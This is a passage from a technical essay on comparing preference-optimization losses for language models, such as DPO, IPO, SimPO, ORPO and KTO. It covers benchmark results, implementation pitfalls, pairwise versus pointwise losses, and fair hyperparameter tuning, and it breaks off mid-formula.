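Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with DPO, IPO, KTO and contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which drops the reference model and adds an SFT term on the chosen response. They used three starting points: the pretrained model, the same model after SFT on UltraChat, and a chat model that Mistral had released. Every run lasted one epoch, with a learning rate of 5e-7 and a beta of 0.1. These are the MT-Bench scores, on a scale that goes up to 10:

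| Starting point | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no SFT | 4.92 | 3.11 | 6.10 | 6.06 |
| After SFT on UltraChat | 6.75 | 6.18 | 6.65 | 6.40 |
| Mistral's released chat model | 7.51 | 7.60 | 7.51 | 7.08 |

The SFT stage added 3.07 points for IPO and 1.83 for DPO, but only 0.55 for KTO and 0.34 for CPO. After SFT, the largest difference between any two losses is 0.57. A comparison that used SFT for one method but not another could therefore produce a gap several times larger than any difference between the losses themselves. CPO probably gains so little from the SFT stage because the SFT term in its own loss partly replaces it.

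The ranking also changes with the starting point. KTO leads DPO by 1.18 points without SFT and trails it by 0.10 with SFT. IPO ranks last from the first two starting points and first from the third. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that KTO outperforms the other methods in all three scenarios, but on MT-Bench it is clearly ahead of DPO only without SFT.

SFT did not help on every benchmark. On GSM8K, the DPO model's score fell from 36.0 without SFT to 30.6 with it, and the KTO model's fell from 42.2 to 34.7. Only IPO did better on math with SFT, rising from 19.9 to 31.3. A comparison that skips SFT will therefore give quite different results on chat and math benchmarks.

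These runs are better evidence about how SFT affects each loss than about which loss is best, because a shared beta of 0.1 means something different in each formula and the shared learning rate was well below what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. The paper also gives the wrong average for DPO's seven reasoning scores after SFT. It reports 65.6, which is also DPO's average in a different table, but the scores average 68.3. The correction moves DPO from below the plain SFT model (66.1) to second place, just behind KTO (68.8).

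### The same loss in different code

Hugging Face's *Comparing DPO with IPO and KTO* is a public collection of chat models from a comparison the company published in January 2024. Hugging Face used one script to train two starting models with each of the three losses at ten values of beta, from 0.01 to 0.9. Only the loss and beta changed between runs for a given model, so the design was close to ideal for isolating the effect of the loss.

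But the shared code computed IPO by summing the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, and IPO's inventors told the team to average them instead. After the team fixed the code and reran the experiments, IPO performed about as well as DPO and better than KTO, which it had not done before.

On the invented pair from the earlier examples, summing and averaging push the model in opposite directions at the same beta. With beta at 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5. The summed gap is 13, so the next update narrows it. Averaging the changes of +5 and −8 over 50 and 60 tokens gives a gap of 0.1 + 0.133 = 0.233, so the loss is 22.7 and the next update widens the gap.

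Summing does follow the published formula, though, which uses the log-probability of the whole response. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) kept the sum in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* and got good results from IPO. Their best beta for it was 0.001 in all three of their chat setups, which gives a target gap of 500. Hugging Face tried nothing below 0.01, where the target is 50, so the summed version may have done badly there because beta was too large. Meng and colleagues also stopped at 0.01. If their code summed the log-probabilities, IPO's poor results in their tables could have the same cause.

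Parameter names can also mislead. Gorbatovski and colleagues warn that some code for one-stage methods uses "beta" for the weight on the preference term, which is lambda in the ORPO paper. Copying a beta value from one program to another may therefore change a different part of the loss.

Running the loss function on a pair with known log-probabilities and comparing the output with a hand calculation catches most of these problems. Checking the loss at the start of training is not enough, because every change in log-probability is then zero and both versions of IPO give a loss of 25 at a beta of 0.1.

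### Turning ORPO and ASFT into second-stage losses

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight losses in one pipeline: DPO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO, noise contrastive alignment (NCA), calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO), anchored preference optimization (the APO-Zero version) and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT). Six already followed a separate SFT stage and had a beta. ORPO and ASFT had neither, so the researchers first had to convert them to match the others.

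Both methods add a preference term, weighted by lambda, to an ordinary SFT loss. Both build that term from the log odds of a response, $o(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{1-p(y)}$, where $p(y)$ is the typical token probability, as before. ORPO uses the difference between the two responses' log odds, and ASFT treats each response separately:

$$L_{\text{ASFT, pref}} = -\log \sigma\big(o(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(-o(y_l)\big)$$

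Applying $\sigma$ to the log odds of a response just returns $p(y)$, so this simplifies to

$$L_{\text{ASFT, pref}} = -\log p(y_w) - \log\big(1 - p(y_l)\big)$$

The first part, $-\log p(y_w)$, is the SFT loss on the chosen response. The full ASFT loss therefore includes it twice. ORPO's preference term expands in a similar way:

$$L_{\text{ORPO, pref}} = -\log p(y_w) - \log\big(1 - p(y_l)\big) + \log\big[\,p(y_w)(1-p(y_l)) + p(y_l)(1-p(y_w))\,\big]$$

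For the worked pair, with $p$ at 0.100 and 0.165, the three parts are 2.30, 0.18 and −1.46. They add up to 1.02, the value found earlier for ORPO's preference term. The expression in square brackets is the probability that exactly one of two independent events happens, so its logarithm can't be positive and ORPO's term is never larger than ASFT's.

From this, Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the separate SFT term may be redundant. The argument is stronger for ASFT than for ORPO, because ORPO's third part cancels some of the first. The gradients show by how much. The table gives the size of each gradient with respect to the average log-probability of each response in the worked pair, or in other words how hard the next update pulls on it:

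| Loss term | Upward pull on the chosen response | Downward push on the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.00 | 0 |
| ASFT preference term | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| ORPO preference term | 0.71 | 0.77 |

ASFT's preference term is mostly SFT on this pair. ORPO's pulls the two responses apart about equally, and its pull weakens as the gap grows, whereas the SFT pull stays at 1. (The paper's own formula for the ASFT gradient has a plus sign where there should be a minus, and code written from it would make rejected responses more likely.)

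Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the conversion on Llama 3.1 8B, using UltraFeedback for both stages so that the extra stage brought in no new data. The one-stage runs lasted one or two epochs, and the two-stage runs had one epoch of SFT and one of preference training. The scores are percentages:

| Starting point and loss | ORPO, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | ORPO, Arena-Hard | ASFT, AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | ASFT, Arena-Hard |
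|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, full loss | 14.8 | 8.4 | 14.5 | 7.5 |
| SFT model, full loss | 13.4 | 7.7 | 11.4 | 7.5 |
| SFT model, preference term only | 24.1 | 15.3 | 16.4 | 10.6 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the SFT model alone scored 6.7 and DPO scored 23.4. Converting ORPO to two stages added 9.3 points and brought it level with DPO on that benchmark, but DPO still scored higher on Arena-Hard, at 17.5. ASFT gained only 1.9 points.

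With the full loss, both methods scored slightly lower when they started from the SFT model instead of the pretrained one. ORPO's gain came from removing the SFT term from its loss after a separate SFT stage. This casts doubt on earlier comparisons, because Meng and colleagues also ran ORPO's full loss on SFT models when they found it up to 11.8 points behind DPO. The gain is also consistent with their finding that adding an SFT term to SimPO lowered its score by more than 12 points.

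However, the one-stage runs did best with lambda at 1, the highest value tried, so a larger weight on the preference term might have improved their results.

The second change was to multiply the log odds by a coefficient, beta, before applying $\sigma$. A beta of 1 gives the original preference terms. Tuning beta raised the length-controlled win rate of Llama 3.1 8B by 3.5 points with ORPO and 8.3 with ASFT. For Llama 3.2 3B summarizing Reddit posts, it raised the win rate by 7.0 points with ORPO and 43.4 with ASFT.

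The gradients may explain why ASFT gained so much more. At a beta of 0.1, its pull on the chosen response in the worked pair is 0.062 and its push on the rejected one is 0.055. The Adam optimizer largely compensates for their small size, and the two are now nearly equal. A small beta therefore changes ASFT from something close to SFT into a loss that also penalizes the rejected response.

Gorbatovski and colleagues present these changes as a way to compare the losses consistently, not as new methods. The "ORPO" in their later results drops the SFT term from its loss and adds a separate SFT stage and a tunable beta, so a good score for it is weak evidence for the one-stage method that Hong and colleagues published.

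They also varied the amount of SFT data, from 1% to 100% of UltraChat's 208,000 dialogues. With 10% of the data, every method reached at least 95% of its full-data score. With less than that, the ranking depended on the amount. DPO and IPO did better than the rest with 1 to 5% of the data, and at 3% ASFT overtook ORPO and SimPO, both of which beat it easily with the full set. Two groups that both report "SFT, then preference training" could therefore rank the methods differently because one of them did very little SFT.

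### Eight losses in one pipeline

In the main experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran SFT on UltraChat and one epoch of preference training on UltraFeedback, with the same batch size, optimizer and schedule throughout. They swept at least six values of beta for each loss and, in most cases, three or four learning rates. SimPO got less tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, with seven values of beta at a single learning rate and a fixed ratio of gamma to beta. All the experiments together took about 651 GPU-days. The best result for each loss was:

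| Loss | Llama 3.2 3B, length-controlled | Llama 3.2 3B, raw | Llama 3.2 3B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B, length-controlled | Llama 3.1 8B, raw | Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 10.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 |
| DPO | 11.4 | 11.8 | 6.8 | 26.8 | 23.7 | 19.0 |
| IPO | 11.2 | 11.7 | 6.8 | 28.2 | 24.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | 10.6 | 11.9 | 6.4 | 27.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
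| ORPO | 10.7 | 12.2 | 6.6 | 28.3 | 28.6 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | 10.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 17.3 |
| NCA | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.1 | 23.2 | 18.7 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | 10.6 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | 10.6 | 9.2 | 5.1 | 20.8 | 16.3 | 13.5 |

In every setup that Meng and colleagues tested, SimPO beat DPO by at least 3.8 points on length-controlled win rate. In this comparison, it leads by 0.8 points on the larger model and trails DPO on the smaller one. IPO trailed DPO by at least 3.3 points in all of those earlier setups, but here it leads by 1.4 points on the larger model.

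Gorbatovski and colleagues overstate this result when they write that, after tuning, all methods perform "similarly or worse than DPO". On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO beats DPO by 4.9 points on raw win rate, about 2.7 times the standard error of the difference if the two scores are treated as independent. Longer answers probably account for much of that lead, since it shrinks to 1.4 points when the benchmark adjusts for length. The two methods can reasonably be called similar only on the length-controlled measure.

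ORPO's lead also depends on one good configuration. Its three best configurations average a length-controlled win rate of 25.7, compared with 26.2 for DPO, 27.0 for SimPO and 27.1 for IPO, which moves it from first to last among the four. ORPO may need more careful tuning than DPO to do equally well.

On Mistral 7B, IPO had the best length-controlled win rate (24.5), but SimPO had the best Arena-Hard score (22.3, compared with 15.9 for IPO), so no single loss led everywhere. DPO looks like a strong baseline that is hard to beat by much, but not the best method.

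### Pairwise and pointwise losses

The clearest pattern in the table is the drop after the fourth loss. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO (in its converted form) are pairwise losses, which depend only on the gap between the two responses' scores. The remaining four are pointwise, like KTO. On Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses average a length-controlled win rate of 27.7, and the pointwise losses average 22.6. Within each group, the best and worst differ by less than 2.5 points.

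Cal-DPO can fairly be grouped with the pointwise losses in practice, although it is not purely pointwise. Its loss combines a DPO-like term with two terms that push each score toward its own target. At the beta that worked best, the targets are about +1,667 and −1,667, so those two terms produce gradients thousands of times larger than the DPO-like term does.

The study doesn't include KTO, the best-known pointwise loss, but APO-Zero is a close substitute. Setting KTO's reference point $z_0$ to zero and both its lambdas to 1, then adding the losses for the two responses in a pair, gives APO-Zero plus a constant. The results are therefore some evidence that KTO is at a disadvantage on paired data, but they don't show how it performs on single labelled responses, the kind of data Ethayarajh and colleagues designed it for.

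Gorbatovski and colleagues used a permutation test to compare the four pairwise losses with the four pointwise ones. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, and the test counts how many of these splits give a gap at least as large as the observed one. For every measure on Llama 3.1 8B, only the observed split did, which gives p = 1/70, or 0.014. This is the smallest p-value the test can produce, and it occurs whenever all four pairwise losses beat all four pointwise ones, however small the margin.

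On Llama 3.2 3B, the gap in raw win rate is only 1.5 points, compared with 7.4 on the larger model, yet p is again 0.014. Arena-Hard also gives the same p-value on both models. The four measures come from the same eight trained models, so they are not four independent confirmations. The test supports the claim that the ordering is unlikely to be luck, but only the scores show how large the gap is.

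The eight losses also differ in whether they divide by length. SimPO, ORPO and ASFT do and the other five don't, and length normalization was the only component that made a noticeable difference by itself in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. The pairwise advantage doesn't depend on it, because DPO and IPO beat NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero, and none of these five losses is normalized. A second claim by Gorbatovski and colleagues, that it matters little whether a loss scores responses by their odds or relative to a reference model, is harder to support. Both odds-based losses use length normalization and none of the reference-based ones do, so the study can't separate the two effects.

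ORPO and ASFT make the cleanest comparison. Their converted forms use the same odds, normalization and kind of beta, and differ only in whether the loss is pairwise. On Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO scores 7.4 points higher than ASFT on both length-controlled win rate and Arena-Hard.

Gorbatovski and colleagues built two more comparisons of this kind for math, where they could check answers without a judge model. They took the scoring formulas from two other variants, AlphaPO and f-DPO, and put each into a pairwise and a pointwise loss. The scores are averages over six math benchmarks, in percent:

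| Scoring formula | Qwen 2.5 7B, pairwise | Qwen 2.5 7B, pointwise | Qwen 2.5 14B, pairwise | Qwen 2.5 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.66 | 29.03 | 32.77 | 30.78 |
| AlphaPO | 29.45 | 29.22 | 31.58 | 29.23 |
| f-DPO, forward-KL version | 26.73 | 26.43 | 28.39 | 27.50 |

The pairwise version scores higher in all six comparisons, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on the smaller model and 0.9 to 2.4 on the larger one. This is better evidence than the permutation test because only the type of loss and its tuned settings change within a row. The advantage on math is real but modest. Among the original eight losses, the two groups overlap on the 7B model, where Cal-DPO and ASFT beat SimPO.

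### Prompt-level bias as an explanation

The advantage of pairwise losses doesn't appear in every setup. When Llama 3.2 3B summarized Reddit posts, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90.2% and 92.6%, and APO-Zero, a pointwise loss, had the highest. Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that pairwise losses do better only on tasks of intermediate difficulty. They classify the Reddit task as easy, and UltraFeedback as hard for the 3B model but intermediate for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

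Their explanation starts from the fact that a model may score all the answers to one prompt higher than all the answers to another. They call this prompt-specific bias. It doesn't change which answer to a given prompt ranks first, but it does affect a pointwise loss.

Suppose the chosen response has a score of 3 and the rejected one a score of 1. A pairwise loss, $-\log\sigma(3-1)$, is 0.13. An ASFT-style pointwise loss, $-\log\sigma(3) - \log\sigma(-1)$, is 1.36. If both scores fall by 2, to 1 and −1, the gap is unchanged, so the pairwise loss is still 0.13, but the pointwise loss falls to 0.63. Pointwise training therefore rewards the model for removing the bias shared by both scores, even when the ranking doesn't improve. Gorbatovski and colleagues prove that a uniform shift in the scores for a prompt never changes a pairwise loss and almost always changes a pointwise one.

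More speculatively, they suggest that removing the bias uses up some of the model's capacity, which leaves less for pairs that it still ranks incorrectly. If the task is easy, the model has enough capacity for both. If the task is very hard, the model has too little capacity to remove much bias, so the two kinds of loss perform alike. Their performance differs on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

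They tested this with tiny neural networks that had one hidden layer of one to eight units. Each network learned to rank 2,000 pairs of made-up responses, with prompts and responses represented as numbers. In one condition, they added 0.9 to the scores of both responses for half of the prompts. Over 1,000 repetitions, pairwise and pointwise losses were equally accurate without this added bias. With the bias, they were hard to tell apart with one hidden unit, pairwise losses were clearly better with three, and all methods converged with more than four. Pointwise losses also reduced the bias in the networks' scores more than pairwise losses did, as the explanation predicts.

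The evidence from language models is weaker. Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each trained model's scores lay between prompts rather than between two answers to the same prompt. On Llama 3.1 8B, this share was larger for the pairwise losses than for the pointwise ones, which fits the explanation. On the 3B model, the results were mixed. These results show that pointwise training removes bias in the setup where it does worse, but not that this is why it does worse.

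The idea of intermediate difficulty is also hard to test, because the study gauges difficulty only by the scores and the size of the model. On math, the groups overlap for Qwen 2.5 7B but separate for the 14B model, so the task would be hard for the 7B model and intermediate for the 14B. UltraFeedback would have to be intermediate for Mistral 7B but hard for Llama 3.2 3B, even though two of the four measures completely separate the groups on the 3B model too.

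A more direct test would subtract the average score of a prompt's two responses before applying a pointwise loss, so that the loss has no bias to remove. If the explanation is right, most of the five-point gap on Llama 3.1 8B should disappear.

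## Tuning the baseline as hard as the new method

Researchers using a shared pipeline still have to choose the learning rate and the hyperparameters inside each loss. Giving every loss the same values doesn't make the comparison fair, because the same number affects each formula differently. Searching for each method's best values solves that problem, but a method can then come out ahead simply because researchers tried more settings for it.

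### The units of beta

DPO's beta multiplies a log-probability term summed over all the tokens in a response, while SimPO's multiplies one averaged per token. For responses of 300 tokens, the scales therefore differ by a factor of 300, and a beta of 2 in SimPO would correspond to about 0.007 in DPO.

The difference matters most for SimPO's target margin. A pair meets the target when its gap, $a(y_w) - a(y_l)$, reaches $\gamma/\beta$. With gamma at 0.5 and beta at 2, the target is 0.25 nats per token, so a typical token of the chosen response has to be about 1.3 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one. With the same gamma and beta at 0.1, the target is 5 nats per token and the ratio is about 150. Log-probabilities can't exceed zero, so the rejected response would have to average −5 or lower, which means a typical token probability below 0.7%. Almost no pair of sensible responses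 can reach this target. In the worked pair, the rejected response averages −1.8, so the gap would be only 1.8 even if every chosen token had probability 1.

A pair's weight in the next update is $\sigma(\gamma - \beta \times \text{gap})$, which shows what an unreachable target does to training:

| Gap, nats per token | Weight with beta at 2 | Weight with beta at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
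| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.57 |

With beta at 2, pairs the model has already learned have little effect on training, but with beta at 0.1, they have almost as much effect as at the start, and SimPO has no reference model to limit the resulting drift. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) ran SimPO with exactly this beta and gamma, alongside DPO with the same beta.

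The opposite mistake, running DPO with beta at 2, would nearly stop training before the model had changed much. A pair's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.12 once the total gap reaches 1 nat. In the worked pair, that takes a change of only about a hundredth of a nat per token in each response.

Copied settings are still common. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a variant with token weights, sets IPO's parameter to 0.1 because it uses that value for DPO's beta and the IPO paper has no recipe for language models. This makes the target gap 5 nats, either for the whole response or per token, depending on whether the code sums or averages. For SimPO, the same paper takes beta and gamma from the official implementation. But the model did not learn at the official learning rate of 1e-6, so the researchers doubled the rate. Published values are a reasonable starting point for a search, but they may not work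 in a new setup.

A statement that all methods were carefully tuned isn't enough to show that the baseline was tuned well, either. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), which proposes a variant for multilingual models, reports thorough tuning across all methods. The search covered three learning rates (5e-7, 8e-6 and 1e-5) and one or two epochs. Every method was then trained at 8e-6, with beta left at DPO's default of 0.1. The search also included no rates between 5e-7 and 8e-6, a range that contains two of the four rates Meng and colleagues tried. Readers need to know which values were tried for each method and which worked best.

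### How a longer search creates a lead

Suppose that two methods are equally good, and that each setting's score is an independent draw from one normal distribution. The researchers report only the best score for each method. If $F(y)$ is the chance that a single setting scores at most $y$, the chance that all $n$ settings do is $F(y)^n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. More settings therefore mean a higher best score. This is the expected best, in standard deviations above the average setting:

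| Settings tried | 3 | 5 | 12 | 24 | 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.63 | 1.95 | 2.23 |

If two methods are equally good but one is tuned over 24 settings and the other over 5, the best of the 24 scores beats the best of the 5 by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, assuming the scores are normally distributed. Each of the 29 settings is equally likely to produce the top score, so the method with 24 settings wins with probability 24/29, or 83%, even if the scores aren't normally distributed.

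Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) used these grid sizes in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with \*PO*, trying 24 combinations of beta and gamma for SimPO and five values of beta for DPO. They combined every point in both grids with the same general training settings, which reduces the imbalance a little. With four learning rates, for example, the counts would be 96 and 20, and SimPO's expected lead would be about 0.6 standard deviations. The search by Meng and colleagues has about the same imbalance, if they ran all 48 combinations for SimPO and all 12 for DPO.

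The sweep in *Tulu 3* allows a rough estimate of this effect in points. Its six runs spanned 10.5 points on a benchmark average. Six draws from a normal distribution span about 2.5 standard deviations on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points and a spurious lead of 2 to 3 points. SimPO's smallest lead over DPO on length-controlled win rate in the original paper was 3.8 points, so unequal search could plausibly account for a good part of a lead of that size.

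But the calculation overstates the effect because it treats scores as independent draws from a normal distribution. Neighboring settings usually score alike, so 24 points on a grid are worth fewer than 24 independent draws. Scores also have a ceiling, which a normal distribution lacks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) uses a more realistic model, in which the score near the best setting is a quadratic function of the hyperparameters plus normal noise from the seed. The difficulty of the search then depends on how many hyperparameters affect the score near the optimum, called the effective number. Ignoring the noise, cutting the gap to the best attainable score to a quarter takes about twice as many random trials with one effective hyperparameter, four times as many with two and eight times as many with three.

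SimPO's loss has two hyperparameters and DPO's has one, which is a fair argument for giving SimPO a larger grid if the aim is to find the best score each method can reach. It doesn't justify stopping DPO's search early, because the spare runs could explore DPO's learning rate, warm-up and number of epochs. Changing the warm-up alone appears to have added almost 2 points to DPO's score in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues. Tuning can also greatly change how a method ranks, as Gorbatovski and colleagues found when they gave ORPO and ASFT a tunable beta.

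Part of the spurious lead comes from measurement noise, and fresh data removes that part. Suppose all the settings are equally good and each measured win rate has a standard error of 1.5 points, about what AlpacaEval 2 gives for a raw win rate. On average, the best of 24 will look 2.9 points better than it is, and the best of 5 will look 1.7 points better. The larger search therefore gains 1.2 points if researchers report results on the same prompts they used to choose the settings, but this gain disappears if they rescore the two winners on new prompts. Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse, and it affects any tuned procedure. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines it in prompt tuning by checking whether the reported gap between a tuned and a default procedure at least has the right sign.

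Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the unfair advantage of a larger search when that search has found a setting that really is better. The higher score is real, but it comes from the search rather than the loss, and only an equal search for the baseline can show that.

### Best score and expected score

Ahrabian and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium with DPO, length-normalized DPO and SimPO on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preference pairs about safety. They tested the models on prompts from a different dataset, HH-RLHF, and scored the answers with a small reward model. Because they did this for every setting in the grid, they could compare whole distributions of scores rather than only the best runs.

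They first matched the best model from each method against the others, then repeated this with the model that beat 75% of the other settings for its method. The table gives the percentage of prompts won by each side (the two don't quite add up to 100, presumably because of ties):

| Matchup | Best setting of each | 75th-percentile setting of each |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO against DPO | 51.1 to 47.5 | 54.3 to 44.3 |
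| Length-normalized DPO against DPO | 49.5 to 49.0 | 51.8 to 45.7 |
| SimPO against length-normalized DPO | 51.1 to 46.4 | 50.1 to 47.3 |

At their best settings, the methods are nearly equal. SimPO leads DPO by 3.6 points, but it was tuned over a far larger grid. Length-normalized DPO, tuned over six values of beta to DPO's five, leads DPO by only 0.4 points. The published version, *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2025), describes their peak performance as similar. One step down from the peak, DPO trails SimPO by 10 points and length-normalized DPO by 6. Many of the DPO runs scored below the SFT model they started from.

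The second comparison is less vulnerable to the best-of-many effect, because adding more settings from the same range raises the expected maximum but leaves the 75th percentile roughly where it was. However, the comparison depends heavily on the range the researchers chose. DPO's betas ran from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, while SimPO's ran from 1 to 2.5. The two highest DPO values, 0.3 and 0.5, lie above the range that Meng and colleagues searched, and Ahrabian and colleagues found that DPO did better with a lower beta. Without those two values, DPO would probably have looked less fragile.

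Lourie, Cho and He (2023) note in *Show Your Work with Confidence* that every comparison based on tuning effort depends on the search space, since any method is easy to tune if the space is small enough. The evidence that DPO is harder to tune is therefore suggestive, but it would be much stronger if each method's search ranges had been equally wide relative to its best values.

From these runs, Ahrabian and colleagues recommend a beta of 0.05 for DPO, 1 to 2 for length-normalized DPO, and 1 to 1.5 with a gamma of about 1.2 for SimPO. The lower ends of the last two ranges are also the lowest values they tried, so the best values may be lower still. SimPO worked best with a lower beta than in the original paper, which they suspect is because their training responses differed in length. Lambert and colleagues settled on a beta of 5 for length-normalized DPO with other data, so even with length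 normalization, a beta tuned on one dataset can't simply be reused on another.

The best score from a thorough search shows what a loss can achieve, which matters to a laboratory that can do hundreds of runs and to anyone making a scientific claim about the loss itself. The expected score is what a team is likely to get from the handful of runs it can do. A method may be ahead on one and behind on the other without the two results contradicting each other.

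*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) found such reversals in older language-processing methods. It ran 50 random trials each for two text classifiers, a simple logistic regression and a convolutional neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with a budget of fewer than 10 trials, and the neural network did with a larger budget. The paper also revisited a published finding, reported without a stated budget, that freezing a pretrained model called ELMo and using its outputs worked better than continuing to train it. Freezing was better for budgets of about 6 hours to a day, but further training was better with a budget of 10 days.

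### An equal sweep for every method

*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) gave each method the same search. The team, mostly at Google, tested preference losses alongside reinforcement learning in over 3,500 training runs. For each method they chose three hyperparameters and, with a few exceptions, tried three values of each, or 27 combinations. The three were the learning rate, the weight of a penalty for drifting from the SFT model, and one hyperparameter specific to the method. They consulted the methods' inventors about the choices.

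All runs started from versions of Google's Gemma with 2 billion parameters, already trained for the task. One task was summarizing Reddit posts and the other was giving helpful and harmless answers. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, in percent, for the preference losses and some of the other methods, with Gemma models of two sizes as judges:

| Method | Type | Summaries, 2B judge | Helpfulness, 2B judge | Summaries, 7B judge | Helpfulness, 7B judge |
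|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (online) | Preference loss | 62 | 67 | 69 | 69 |
| IPO | Preference loss | 66 | 48 | 69 | 51 |
| GPO | Preference loss | 61 | 46 | 64 | 49 |
| DRO | Preference loss | 58 | 52 | 61 | 58 |
| KTO | Preference loss | 52 | 56 | 57 | 59 |
| SLiC | Preference loss | 48 | 49 | 48 | 52 |
| EXO | Preference loss | 48 | 43 | 51 | 48 |
| RSO | Selects among samples | 58 | 61 | 61 | 66 |
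| Best-of-N cloning | Imitates the best sample | 64 | 52 | 68 | 58 |
| GRPO | Reinforcement learning | 65 | 63 | 75 | 68 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | Reinforcement learning | 66 | 64 | 69 | 69 |
| PPO | Reinforcement learning | 54 | 57 | 58 | 59 |

DPO is the only preference loss above 60% in all four columns, which is good evidence that a tuned DPO is hard to beat. The large qualification is that Spangher and colleagues used an online version, which collects new preferences during training, while the DPO in the previous sections learns from a fixed dataset. Fresh data could account for part of the online version's strength.

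The paper's abstract lists IPO among the top performers, but only because of its results on summaries. On helpfulness, it scored 48% with the smaller judge, so it did no better than the model it started from. Averaging the two tasks would obscure this weak helpfulness result.

Each win rate is based on 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3.5 points, and the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 5. IPO's 4-point lead over DPO on summaries is smaller than that standard error, while DPO's 19-point lead on helpfulness is much larger. Spangher and colleagues also estimate that their judge is right about 70% of the time. If its errors were purely random, a true win rate of 80% would show up as 62% and one of 90% as 66%, so real differences may be two and a half times as large as the measured ones. Systematic errors, such as a bias toward one method's style, would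 instead distort the ranking.

Equal budgets didn't guarantee good tuning. The stated learning rates were 1e-7, 1e-6 and 1e-5, and most of the winning configurations, including DPO's on both tasks, used 1e-7. That was the lowest stated rate, so the optimum for these methods could be lower still. Some other winning configurations used 5e-7, which isn't one of the stated rates, so the search must have included more than the described sweep.

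The reported best beta for DPO on summaries is also puzzling, because it was 0. In the standard DPO loss, a beta of 0 makes the loss 0.693 for every pair whatever the model does, so anyone who copied that value into an ordinary DPO program would get the starting model back. Spangher and colleagues must be using "beta" to mean something else, perhaps an extra penalty, with the drift weight playing the usual role of beta.

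### Running the search

Each method should get the same number of tuning runs, fixed in advance and including any early runs used to find a workable range. If some methods need more compute per run, Lourie and colleagues recommend measuring the budget as the number of trials multiplied by the average compute per trial. This could matter for SimPO, which took almost half the time of DPO in the experiments of Ahrabian and colleagues. But storing the reference model's log-probabilities once for the whole DPO sweep removes most of the difference.

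Random draws are better than a grid here. A grid of three values for each of three hyperparameters takes 27 runs but tests only three learning rates, whereas 27 random draws test 27. The expected-score calculation below also requires independent draws. Learning rate and beta should be drawn on a logarithmic scale, because going from 0.01 to 0.02 can matter as much as going from 0.1 to 0.2.

The ranges should be centered on each method's own published values and be about equally wide in proportion. For SimPO, sampling beta and the ratio of gamma to beta helps, since the ratio is the target in nats per token and keeps its meaning when beta changes. In Meng and colleagues' chosen settings, the ratio is between 0.12 and 0.8.

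A sweep can cover the published beta values and still miss good learning rates. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares SimPO with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 project, using pairs of answers from two weaker models. Its SimPO sweep has four combinations of beta and gamma that roughly follow the published ranges, four learning rates and two dataset sizes. SimPO finished 1 point behind DPO on an average of 11 benchmarks (62.4 against 63.4) and almost 8 points behind on AlpacaEval 2. However, the learning rates ran from 5e-8 to 3e-7, and 3e-7 was the lowest that Meng and colleagues tried. SimPO may have been the poorly tuned method this time, so the result is weak evidence against it.

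When the best value lies at the edge of a range, the range should be widened and the search continued, with the same number of extra runs for every method. Otherwise nobody knows how much better the method could do. This happened in three of the four setups in the original SimPO experiments:

| Setup | Best beta | Best gamma | Best learning rate | At the edge of the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
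| Mistral Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 3e-7 | Highest gamma, lowest learning rate |
| Mistral Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 5e-7 | Lowest gamma |
| Llama 3 Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 6e-7 | Neither |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1e-6 | Highest learning rate |

The SimPO paper tried only two values of beta for SimPO, so the best value was always at an edge of the search range. A beta of 10 later worked better for Llama 3 Instruct, so the paper under-tuned SimPO and may have under-tuned the baselines too.

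Researchers need separate data to choose the winning setting. They can score every run on a set of validation prompts, pick one setting per method, and only then run the benchmark they intend to report, once for each method. Choosing settings on AlpacaEval 2 and then reporting AlpacaEval 2 scores brings back the winner's curse.

The discarded runs are still useful, because they show how each method does on a smaller budget. Dodge and colleagues devised a way to estimate this without further training. Sort the $N$ validation scores from lowest to highest, $v_1$ to $v_N$. The expected best score from $k$ random trials is then approximately

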